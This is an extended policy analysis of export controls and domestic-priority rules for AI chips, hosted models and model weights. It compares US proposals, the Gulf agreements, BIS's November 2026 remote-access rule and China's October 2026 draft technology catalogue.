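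Much of the idea behind GAIN survived. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, says that the administration put GAIN's "core principles" into the January rule. Banks then introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act with Warren and four other senators in April 2026. The introduced text, published as the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), would require the Commerce Department to certify to Congress, at least 30 days before approving a licence, that the sale would not make advanced chips, or parts such as high-bandwidth memory, less available to Americans. This moves the burden from the seller to the government, and the bill includes no right of first refusal.

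Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies lobbied against these provisions too, but with less success. According to American Compass, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an AI OVERWATCH bill by 42 to 2 in January. By 9 December the measure was in the House's final version of the 2027 defence bill, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within days. It would also block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Americans would not need priority over Chinese buyers for those chips, because Chinese buyers could not order them.

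### Who goes short under each rule

Suppose suppliers can provide 100 units of compute, home buyers want 80 and foreign buyers want 60. If suppliers fill the same share of every order, each buyer gets 100/140, or about 71%, of what it wants. Foreign buyers receive about 43 units, which leaves them 29% short. If suppliers serve home buyers first, home buyers get all 80 units and foreign buyers get the remaining 20, which leaves them 67% short. Serving home buyers first therefore shifts about 23 units from foreign buyers to home buyers.

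Under home-first rationing, foreign buyers also absorb every later change in home demand. If home demand rises by a tenth, to 88 units, foreign buyers get 12 units, 80% less than they want. Under equal rationing they would get 32% less than they want. A hospital or ministry abroad could find the risk of such swings harder to manage than a smaller, predictable shortfall.

The results change if the rule separates allies from countries of concern, as the GAIN AI Act would have done. Say that allies account for 40 of the 60 foreign units and countries of concern for 20, and that suppliers share whatever is left evenly:

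| Rule | Home buyers (want 80) | Allies (want 40) | Countries of concern (want 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rationing | 57 | 29 | 14 |
| Home first, ahead of all foreigners | 80 | 13 | 7 |
| Home first, ahead of countries of concern only | 67 | 33 | 0 |

Allies do better under the GAIN-style rule than under equal rationing, because they share in the chips that China cannot buy. They do far worse if home buyers are served before everyone else. The January rule's 50% cap might do little by itself. Under equal rationing in this example, countries of concern get 14 units against 57 at home, well under half, so the cap would not limit their purchases.

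### Objections and replies

Nvidia said in September 2025 that it never deprives American customers to serve the rest of the world. The sponsors state the opposite in their text, writing that Americans wait "many months, if not longer" for the latest chips while sellers supply embargoed countries and their close partners. Neither side has published the order books that would settle the dispute. The CNAS evidence on shared factories and memory makes it plausible that foreign sales displace some American orders, at least for newly made chips, but does not measure how many. The January rule requires exporters to report figures on American shipments to BIS, and publishing a summary of them would help answer the question.

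A second group of critics worries about American chipmakers' position abroad. Brookings argues that the GAIN AI Act would undermine the global market for US chips and could weaken the American lead it was meant to protect. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says the bill would revive key features of the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, which limited chip exports to much of the world, and would cover even older chips. The amendment's thresholds are indeed low enough to cover Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020, and buyers in the middle tier would need a licence for it.

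Supporters can reply that a chipmaker loses little revenue during a shortage, since an American buyer takes the same chips at the same price. But the chipmaker may lose customers later, because a Chinese firm that cannot buy from Nvidia may adapt its software to Huawei's chips and stay with them after the shortage ends. This objection is weaker if continued sales would not have kept the customer. CNAS calls it an "illusion" that selling chips can trap China in the American technology system, and Beijing's efforts to discourage H200 purchases support that view. The objection is stronger for countries in the middle tier, whose governments are not trying to replace American suppliers but might start if licences became slow or uncertain.

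Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) calls the proposal a government-imposed price control that could distort supply chains. That is only partly right, because the bill would set no price. An American using the right of first refusal would have to match what the foreign buyer had agreed to pay, so the right is worth most to companies with plenty of money. The sponsors say they want to help small businesses, startups and universities, but many of those are short of compute because they cannot afford it. A subsidy or a public computing centre would help them more directly than the right to buy first.

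The White House's reasons for objecting were less clear. Mintz put Sacks's opposition in the context of the administration's support for deregulation and more technology exports, but four months later the same administration adopted a rule with many of the same conditions. The main difference is that officials control the conditions in the rule. CNAS describes the January rule as a statement of current policy, which officials can change at any stage or override for a particular sale, whereas the GAIN AI Act would have required them to refuse any application without the certificate. The White House probably objected more to losing that discretion than to the principle of serving Americans first.

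Other countries may also copy home-first rules, and the United States is an importer too. Nvidia designs its chips in California but depends on Taiwanese factories and Korean memory. If Taiwan or South Korea decided to serve its own firms first when production was scarce, American buyers would be in the same position as the foreigners in the rationing example.

### What a president could order now

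The Defense Production Act of 1950 already allows a US president to give some customers priority. The president can require companies to accept and fill orders that support national defence before their other business, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. An agency or contractor places a "rated" order, and the supplier must reschedule its unrated customers if it cannot otherwise meet the delivery date. Congress has to renew these powers periodically. The Act's wording is probably broad enough to cover cloud capacity as well as chips.

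The Defense Production Act is much less suited to a general preference for Americans. It defines national defence broadly enough to include energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a power-grid operator might qualify, but an insurance company's chatbot would not. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting normal supply. The president could use the Act to tell Nvidia which customers to serve first, but not to compel TSMC's factories in Taiwan to make more chips.

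The Act has supported export limits before. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep certain masks and gloves for domestic use unless the agency approved their export. 3M, a large respirator maker, said officials had also asked it to stop supplying Canada and Latin America. The company publicly warned of humanitarian consequences and retaliation by other countries. It later reached an agreement that let those exports continue.

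No government appears to have ordered a developer to serve home users first because compute was short. The June 2026 order against Anthropic shut out foreigners on security grounds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company drop limits on military uses of Claude. That dispute, however, was about the terms of use. So far developers have rationed hosted access themselves, by subscription plan and time of day. Heim told Scientific American that developers prefer usage limits to higher prices so that everyone gets some service.

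A home-first order for hosted models would work differently from one for chips. Demand peaks when people are awake, so machines reserved for Americans during the day could serve much of Asia while Americans sleep. Foreign users might then lose speed at certain hours without losing the service. But developers also use compute for their own research, which takes around 60% of the total according to reports cited by Heim. Officials would have to decide whether developing a company's next model counts as home use. If it does, foreign customers could have very little spare capacity at any hour.

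### The vaccine export controls of 2021

Covid-19 vaccines are the closest precedent for producing countries supplying a scarce, advanced product to their own people first. The European Union and the United States did this in quite different ways, and neither had to abandon the trading system. World Trade Organization rules leave some room for temporary export limits during critical shortages.

The EU introduced export authorisations at the end of January 2021, after AstraZeneca said it would deliver far fewer doses than Europe expected. Manufacturers with EU purchase contracts needed approval before shipping vaccines to most wealthy countries, while many poorer countries were exempt. On 4 March Italy, with the European Commission's support, blocked about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia. By 24 March the Commission had approved 380 requests, covering some 43 million doses, and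 refused only the Australian shipment. It then tightened the rules so that officials would also consider how many people the destination had already vaccinated and whether it exported vaccines itself.

The number of refusals probably understates the effect of a licence system. In April, the Australian government said that 3.1 million of the 3.8 million vaccine doses it expected from Europe had not arrived. The European Commission replied that it had blocked only one shipment and that AstraZeneca was responsible for the rest. Both statements could be true, since a company that expects a refusal may never apply. An importing country that wants to measure the effect should therefore count deliveries as well as refusals.

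The US government kept its vaccine supply at home without formally banning exports. It had bought much of the early American output in advance, and it used priority-rated orders to get materials to its manufacturers. In March 2021 it agreed to lend Mexico and Canada about 4 million AstraZeneca doses, which American regulators had not yet authorised. The next month Adar Poonawalla, head of the Serum Institute of India, publicly asked President Biden to lift what he called an embargo on raw materials. India was meanwhile holding back vaccines for its own population, which delayed up to 90 million doses the international COVAX programme had expected in March and April.

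Partners objected loudly at first. The EU moved to override part of the Brexit agreement on Northern Ireland to stop vaccines reaching Britain by that route, but dropped the plan within hours after protests from London, Dublin and Belfast. Australia asked the Commission to review Italy's decision, though its prime minister, Scott Morrison, said he understood why a country with hundreds of deaths a day had acted. In the longer term, partners tried to depend less on others, and Australia and Canada both made agreements with Moderna to build vaccine plants at home.

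Domestic priority for compute looks more serious for importers than the vaccine restrictions were. A population needs only so many doses, so rich countries had vaccines to spare within months and the restrictions faded. The EU ended its authorisation scheme that December. Demand for compute has no similar ceiling, because a developer with more chips can train a larger model or serve more users. If the Bank of America projection is right, officials who introduced a temporary home-first rule in 2026 could still cite a shortage to justify it three years later.

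## The case for exporting widely on negotiated terms

Supporters of exporting widely see a foreign sale as an investment, while supporters of withholding and of domestic priority see it as a loss to the producing country. A foreign government that fills its data centres with American chips and trains its engineers on American software will probably buy the next generation too, because switching would mean rewriting code and retraining staff. The producing country earns revenue that pays for further research. Its officials can also ask for something in return for each licence, usually security rules and a say over who owns and uses the equipment.

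The argument is strongest when buyers have alternatives. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration warned that countries would turn to America's rivals if the United States did not meet their demand. The warning was weak for chips in 2026, because China probably had few good ones to spare. CNAS expected Chinese chip output to be small, and Chinese companies were still renting American chips abroad. The warning is more convincing for models, since anyone can already download Chinese ones.

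### Choosing partners deal by deal or by alliance

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order on 23 July 2025. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, servers, cloud services, models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming. Each group must name its target countries and say who would build, own and operate the data centres. The Commerce Department chooses which packages to promote, and the government can support them with loans, guarantees, equity investments and insurance against political risk. The companies still need any export licence that the ordinary rules require.

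A package like this suits a government that wants working AI services but has few engineers. It also makes the buyer more dependent on the supplier than a shipment of chips would, because the buyer may struggle to replace one part it dislikes without disrupting the rest.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, proposes that the partners form a coalition of democracies, whereas Trump's order sets no political test for buyers. A lasting coalition could make terms more predictable than separate deals do, and harder for one administration to rewrite alone.

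However, choosing customers by political system would produce a very different list. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, which have made some of the largest deals, are monarchies. Brazil and Indonesia are democracies, but in November 2026 the US government named both as diversion risks, places from which chips might reach buyers it has not approved. A country's political system does not determine how well it enforces customs rules or guards data centres, so a coalition would need security tests as well as a political one.

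### What sellers ask for

American officials have used five main kinds of terms, alone or together.

| Term | What the buyer may have to accept | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and operation | An American company owns or runs some or all of the site | The host state still controls the land, the power supply and the police |
| Customers | Little or no service to Chinese companies | A customer can hide its real owner or rent through a middleman |
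| Security | Guards, cyber defences, staff vetting, no Chinese hardware | Foreign officials can inspect only occasionally |
| Reporting | Regular lists of chips, quantities and users | Somebody has to check the lists |
| Investment | Money for data centres or factories in the producing country | Pledges are often vague and take years to verify |

Unlike the other terms, investment is part of the price and does nothing to keep chips away from an adversary. A rich buyer can offer a great deal of it, so officials may be tempted to accept money where they should insist on security.

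A producing country can enforce its terms mainly by withholding the next shipment. This gives it leverage over a customer that is still expanding, but much less over one that already has what it needs.

### The Gulf agreements

The United States has required licences for advanced chips bound for the Gulf since 2023, partly because officials feared that China would gain access to them through companies there. G42, the leading AI company in the UAE, agreed to remove the Chinese equipment it had used, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under security assurances that the US and UAE governments supported.

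In May 2025, Trump and the UAE's president announced a much larger project, a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the campus could run around 2.5 million of them. G42 would build the campus, and American companies would operate the data centres and sell cloud services across the region. Press reports described a preliminary understanding that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies.

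In return, the UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to guard against diversion. It also agreed to fund data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Two months earlier it had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, more than twice its annual economic output.

Saudi Arabia negotiated through Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. Nvidia said it would supply Humain with several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000.

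The chips arrived long after the announcements. Microsoft received licences for its own sites in the UAE in September 2025. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The UAE's licence-free access followed in July 2026.

The order of these steps supports the case for negotiated terms. American operators went first, the local companies followed with a fixed quantity, and the UAE's exemption came last, so officials could watch how each stage went. But the two sides have not published the full licence conditions, and outsiders cannot judge how well the buyers have kept them.

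Critics have other concerns. American companies are putting billions of dollars into buildings that a foreign government could seize or cut off from power, which gives the host leverage too. The promise to fund matching data centres in the United States is worth less during a chip shortage, because money can pay for buildings and power but cannot increase the supply of chips. The announced terms deal mainly with China and offer little protection to people in the Gulf whose own governments might use the computing power for surveillance.

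### From three tiers to a list of five countries

Few importing countries can bargain as Abu Dhabi did. Most depend on general rules, and American rules changed twice in less than two years.

In its last days, the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, officials wanted a "trusted technology ecosystem" that would keep advanced AI from adversaries. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and added the control on model weights.

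| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Few limits for companies based there |
| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Poland, Switzerland, Singapore and the UAE | Licences and a national cap, with extra room for approved companies |
| 3 | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | Presumption of denial |

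The cap for each country in the second tier was a combined TPP of 790 million through 2027. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap allowed about 50,000 of them. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer did not count towards the cap.

The Biden rule favoured American cloud companies abroad because they could win approval to build outside these national caps. Approved companies had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one second-tier country.

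Chipmakers and several partner governments protested the rule. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The 35,000 GB300s that officials later approved for G42 alone, under the Gulf agreements, had more computing power than the rule's basic cap would have allowed the entire UAE.

Older restrictions stayed in force. BIS (2026) reminded exporters in its May guidance that they still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the chips were going. But a Malaysian company could generally buy them without a licence for a site in Malaysia and then rent them to a Chinese developer. BIS had issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing power over the cloud was not an export, and repeated it in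 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

The Trump administration took 18 months to replace the tiers. Commerce issued the new rule, but BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was slow to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

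BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes the rental gap with a licence requirement that applies worldwide. A seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre above the threshold of 12 million TPP for companies from Macau or arms-embargoed countries. BIS reviews these applications case by case. Since an H200 has the same TPP as an H100, the exact number of chips is:

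12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre therefore crosses the threshold when it provides Chinese companies with 758 H200s. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 are enough to cross it.

This is a small cluster by the standards of 2026, but still useful. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H200. A customer renting 757 H200s could supply that many chip-hours in about five months. The limit would not prevent a Chinese company from repeating that training run, though it would make training a much larger model very slow.

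A customer cannot easily avoid the limit by splitting its work between sites. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts data centres together if they share resources and balance workloads over a network. Two separate sites with 700 chips each could still serve the same Chinese company, but the company would have trouble using all 1,400 chips for one training run.

A data centre's owner or operator also needs a licence if the centre bought its chips for local users and later provides Chinese companies with more than the threshold. The 90-day deadline for sites already above the threshold is 17 February 2027.

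BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what to show people on shopping sites and social media. The exemption should let ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, keep renting chips to choose which videos users see, but it would not cover training a large language model. That distinction may be hard to enforce, because the same chips can do both jobs and a data-centre operator may not know what a customer is running.

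A second licence requirement applies to shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final users are. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. They are exempt only from this requirement, so an American-owned data centre in Johor still needs a licence if it gives Chinese companies more than the threshold.

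The rule also affects chip designers. Factories that make advanced chips must presume that a design is for data-centre AI unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption for designers in places that need a licence for AI chips, so a Malaysian start-up could find it harder to have an ordinary advanced processor made.

BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time. India, Poland and Switzerland no longer face even a dormant cap. Older licence requirements remain for the Gulf and some other countries. BIS can add countries to the list of five. It also warned that governments tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system.

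### The evidence for choosing the five

BIS said it chose the five countries because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The best-known evidence concerns Megaspeed, which rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. American authorities suspect it of sending advanced Nvidia chips on to China. Its former head, Alice Huang, reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

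The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to it, and American agents inspected the company's Singapore operations with the help of local police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore ran its own inquiry into possible false declarations about servers. It gave Alice Huang a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information to the police and barred her from returning.

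Megaspeed is suspected of illegally moving chips, but it could also serve Chinese customers lawfully by renting them chips that stay in Malaysia. A licence for shipments to Malaysia addresses the illegal movement, since officials can check the buyer before the chips are shipped. The worldwide data-centre requirement addresses the rentals.

Nvidia attributed 22% of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips were in use there, according to 2025 figures that Tham (2026) reports in *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their final destinations without entering the country. Many companies handle their orders through Singapore, so the gap is not evidence of smuggling. But it does show that American officials can learn very little from sales records about where the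 chips are.

The case against Brazil is much weaker. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, notes that BIS identified no Brazilian company involved in diversion and gave no evidence of a specific case there, and describes Brazil's inclusion as preventive. Souza argues in *Data center no Brasil* that a data centre for ByteDance in the state of Ceará may help explain the inclusion. But the data centre is a reason to worry about remote access, which the worldwide requirement already covers, so Brazil could reasonably ask what the extra licence for shipments adds.

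### How Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil responded

Singapore chose to cooperate. On the day BIS announced the rule, a government spokesperson defended the country as "a trusted international business hub" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Wong said the next day that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act against companies that used it to get around them. He offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips.

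He expected Singapore to manage the effect on chips that are only billed through the country, and was more concerned about those that local companies and data centres use. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, met Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, on 17 November. They agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" by users in Singapore. Singapore had few other suppliers and was trying to return to a negotiated deal in place of a general restriction, and it could offer inspections in exchange.

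Malaysia had more to lose. Mustaffa (2026) reported in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that it attracted RM123.5 billion in data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. Banks reacted before BIS had published the rule. On 13 November, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centres had stalled. Some of those projects may have depended on Chinese tenants, but lenders could also hesitate over any project that might wait months for chips.

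Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data-centre operators should comply with US AI chip rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). His government was also asking Washington for clarification and investigating alleged re-exports. It planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once the United States officially communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

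On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies, but would not agree to stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). He said he had told Trump this in Manila. He added that Malaysia had "no other choice" on the American conditions if it wanted its semiconductor industry to advance.

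Anwar said those conditions required American companies to export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. That does not match BIS's summary of the November rule, which controls shipments of advanced chips into Malaysia. He may have meant a separate part of the trade talks. Either way, even if Malaysia refuses to exclude Chinese investors, a data centre with Chinese customers may still be unable to get American chips.

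Brazil's government said it was assessing the impact of US restrictions on chip imports, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Its science ministry plans to spend about R$1 billion on expanding its supercomputing capacity, which could require thousands of advanced chips. Depending on which chips it chooses, a Brazilian public laboratory may now need US permission to receive them.

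### Whether the exemption favours American cloud companies

Queiroz points out that a Brazilian company planning a data centre may need a licence for the same chips that an American multinational could bring into Brazil without one. Brazil created the Redata tax scheme to encourage data-centre investment, so American-owned companies could benefit from both a Brazilian incentive and an American exemption. A Brazilian competitor could lose lenders and customers while it waited for its licence.

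The advantage remains even if BIS approves every Brazilian application. It is larger than the one in the AI Diffusion Rule because American companies no longer face a 7% limit on how much of their computing power they can put in one country.

BIS did not mention it in its press release, but the exemption can be defended on security grounds. American courts and regulators can enforce rules against a parent company in Seattle far more easily than against one in São Paulo. The exemption also requires monthly reports on the chips, their computing power, quantities and recipients, which would help officials notice missing equipment.

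That argument justifies asking more of buyers who are harder to supervise, but it does not require basing exemptions on nationality. A Brazilian company could file the same monthly reports, accept inspections and agree to penalties. The United States has already given approved companies in the UAE licence-free access, so it has a model for extending the exemption to foreign buyers it trusts. Companies and governments in the five countries can ask for similar treatment in public comments on the rule, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

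## The case for selling the service but keeping the weights

Hosted access puts no valuable equipment on foreign soil, unlike an American-owned data centre in Johor or Abu Dhabi. The foreign customer sends questions and pays for answers, while the supplier keeps the weights, a record of the questions and the ability to close the account. Supporters of this position are happy to sell the service abroad but oppose handing over a copy of the model, because that would give the capability away permanently.

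Part of the case is commercial. Once a developer publishes its weights, any cloud company can rent out the same model, so the developer has to compete with companies that paid nothing to train it. In 2025 Alibaba published most of its Qwen3 models but sold the largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a service.

Keeping the weights also lets a developer update a model's safeguards for every user. After the June shutdown, Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5, and every user had it as soon as the service returned. A developer that has published its weights can release a safer version, but it cannot make anyone replace the old one.

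Hosting a model does not fully protect it, though, because customers can use its answers to train another model, a practice called distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had done this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic could close the accounts but not recover the answers already collected.

The commercial argument is also weaker for very large models. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up its weights). Storing them at four bits each takes 1.4 trillion bytes. An Nvidia H200 has 141 billion bytes of memory, so an operator needs ten just to hold the model, or 20 at eight bits per parameter. Most customers will rent access rather than run the model themselves, some of them from Moonshot, which charges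 a third of Claude Fable 5's price, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

### What China proposed in October 2026

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. Officials added recommendation algorithms in 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's CSET, describes the addition of battery-making technologies in July 2025 as a sign of confidence that China leads the world in them.

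On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI. They would prohibit 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26. The official text, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), is usually called Announcement No. 48. Its AI items cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power.

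The prohibited AI items are fairly narrow. They include models trained on China's "core data" and high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or central government work, according to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). Chinese law defines core data by its importance to national security, the economy and major public interests. A ministry spokesperson also listed AI that generates and mutates malicious code, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). AI that helps people find software flaws would only be restricted.

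Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive legal category, would need a licence whatever their size. For other models, the ministries set numerical tests. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, lists three:

- The developer used more than 10^26 floating-point operations to train the model.
- The model has more than 2 trillion parameters.
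- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

One of these conditions appears to be enough, since Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the controls would cover models above 2 trillion parameters and mentions no other condition.

In a few years a model with 2 trillion parameters may be ordinary, and officials would have to raise the parameter threshold or license many unremarkable models. The spokesperson did promise to remove outdated technologies from the list. The ranking test moves with the frontier, but a developer can't know at the start of training whether the finished model will be in the top ten. Evaluators also disagree about rankings, which can change within weeks.

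The draft also covers hardware. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions design technology for AI chips with stacked components, and Yuyuan Tantian mentions the high-speed links that join chips into large clusters. China has few advanced chips to withhold, so these items mostly protect know-how it may later want to sell or keep to itself.

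### Service, private copy or public release

The ministry's spokesperson said the controls depend on whether restricted technology leaves China. A foreigner who uses a model on the restricted list through an API receives only its outputs, so the ministry does not count that as an export of the model.

| How the foreigner gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or software subscription | No export licence |
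| A lightweight version on the user's own device | No export licence |
| A copy on the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| A new public release of the weights | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| A private copy on a foreign customer's machines | Ordinary licence |

Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that the ministry made the concession for a company's own overseas cloud because it considers the risk there relatively controllable. The developer still runs the machines in that cloud.

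The treatment of public releases is harder to explain. Moonshot would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model at one bank in Jakarta, but could publish the same weights to everyone, including that bank, with little more than a filing. If officials cared only about keeping the capability in China, they would control public releases more strictly than private deals. They say they want to support open-source development. Another reason may be that a private deal can include engineers, unpublished code and training methods as well as the weights, and that other Chinese companies can build on a public release but get nothing from a private deal.

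In China's draft, the principle of keeping the weights therefore applies only to private copies. For public releases, the draft gives officials advance notice and a procedure they could tighten later. A company would still have to apply, and "automatic" describes how officials promise to handle applications now.

The exemption for hosted services also may not cover prohibited models. The spokesperson mentioned only services built on restricted models, so a company that trained a model on core data could not safely assume that it may sell foreigners access through an API.

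The ministry says the revision does not target any country, and Yuyuan Tantian contrasts it with American policies that sort countries into tiers or camps. But the ministry also promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, when they need the technology for joint training, sharing or rule-making. This preference is milder than the American tiers, but it still depends on membership.

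### The registration duty

The export list is a draft, but one part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a listed technology has had to register with the commerce ministry first. The duty lasts until a revised catalogue takes effect, and it covers exports that had begun but were not complete. Under MOFCOM's text, a company must register if it:

- transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad;
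- licenses technology from China for use abroad;
- comes under foreign ownership or control, where it holds the technology; or
- receives a notice from the ministry requiring it to register.

The company must name the recipient, destination, technology, purpose and expected value. This requirement suits a contract with one buyer much better than an open release, where anyone may download the model and nobody pays. The company must also decide for itself whether its technology is on the list.

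Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, warned that registration could affect foreign investments and company takeovers as well as ordinary technology sales, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). In the same report, Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics pointed out that an export control is usually not a ban.

Early practice supports Xu. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, so the report's new information was that the new procedure had not stopped further transfers. These two quick successes are encouraging but limited evidence, because both companies are prominent and the account that announced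 them is close to the state. They don't show how officials treat a smaller company or a more sensitive model.

Public comments closed on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have published a final list by early December, and they set no deadline in the announcement. Until they publish the list, companies have to register but do not need the new licences.

The delay may give Beijing something to bargain with. China and the United States had recently agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and to start talks on AI. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, told reporters that the draft showed how fragile the truce was and that Washington might soon retaliate. The ministry calls the revision routine, and officials had been preparing it for months, so the timing alone does not prove they meant it as a threat.

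### Testing Kimi K3 against the thresholds

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 17 July and published the weights and a technical report on 27 July, according to *如何炼成全球参数最大开源模型* (People's Daily, 2026). Because the weights are public, the draft would not restrict them, but they can still illustrate how the tests would affect a similar model.

**Parameters.** K3 has 2.8 trillion, 40% above the line. It passes this test easily.

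Xinhua reported in July that K3 ranked third in overall intelligence on tests run by Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 would have met the top-ten test at that time.

**Training operations.** This one takes some estimation. A common rule of thumb for the main training run is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text a model learns from. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Moonshot said that its earlier K2 used 32 billion of its 1 trillion parameters at a time and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. If K3 uses the same share, about 90 billion of its parameters are active. The number of tokens needed to reach the threshold would then be:

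10^26 ÷ (6 × 90 billion) ≈ 185 trillion

That is about twelve times what K2 trained on, so K3 probably falls well short of the operations test, though later stages of training add to the total and K3's active share may be higher. The ministries would have missed one of the world's best models if they had relied on this test alone.

A successor with 2.8 trillion parameters would need a licence because of its size alone, but Moonshot could sell access to it worldwide without one. If Moonshot published the weights, it could expect an automatic licence, as long as it had not trained the model on core data and the model did not fall under another prohibited item. It would face the greatest uncertainty if it wanted to license the weights privately to a foreign company.

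Shrinking the model would not help much. *从1.6万亿到5万亿*, a self-published post on the Chinese finance site Eastmoney, lists DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 at 1.6 trillion parameters each and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max at 2.4 trillion. The size test would cover only the Alibaba model, but the ranking test could cover any of the three.

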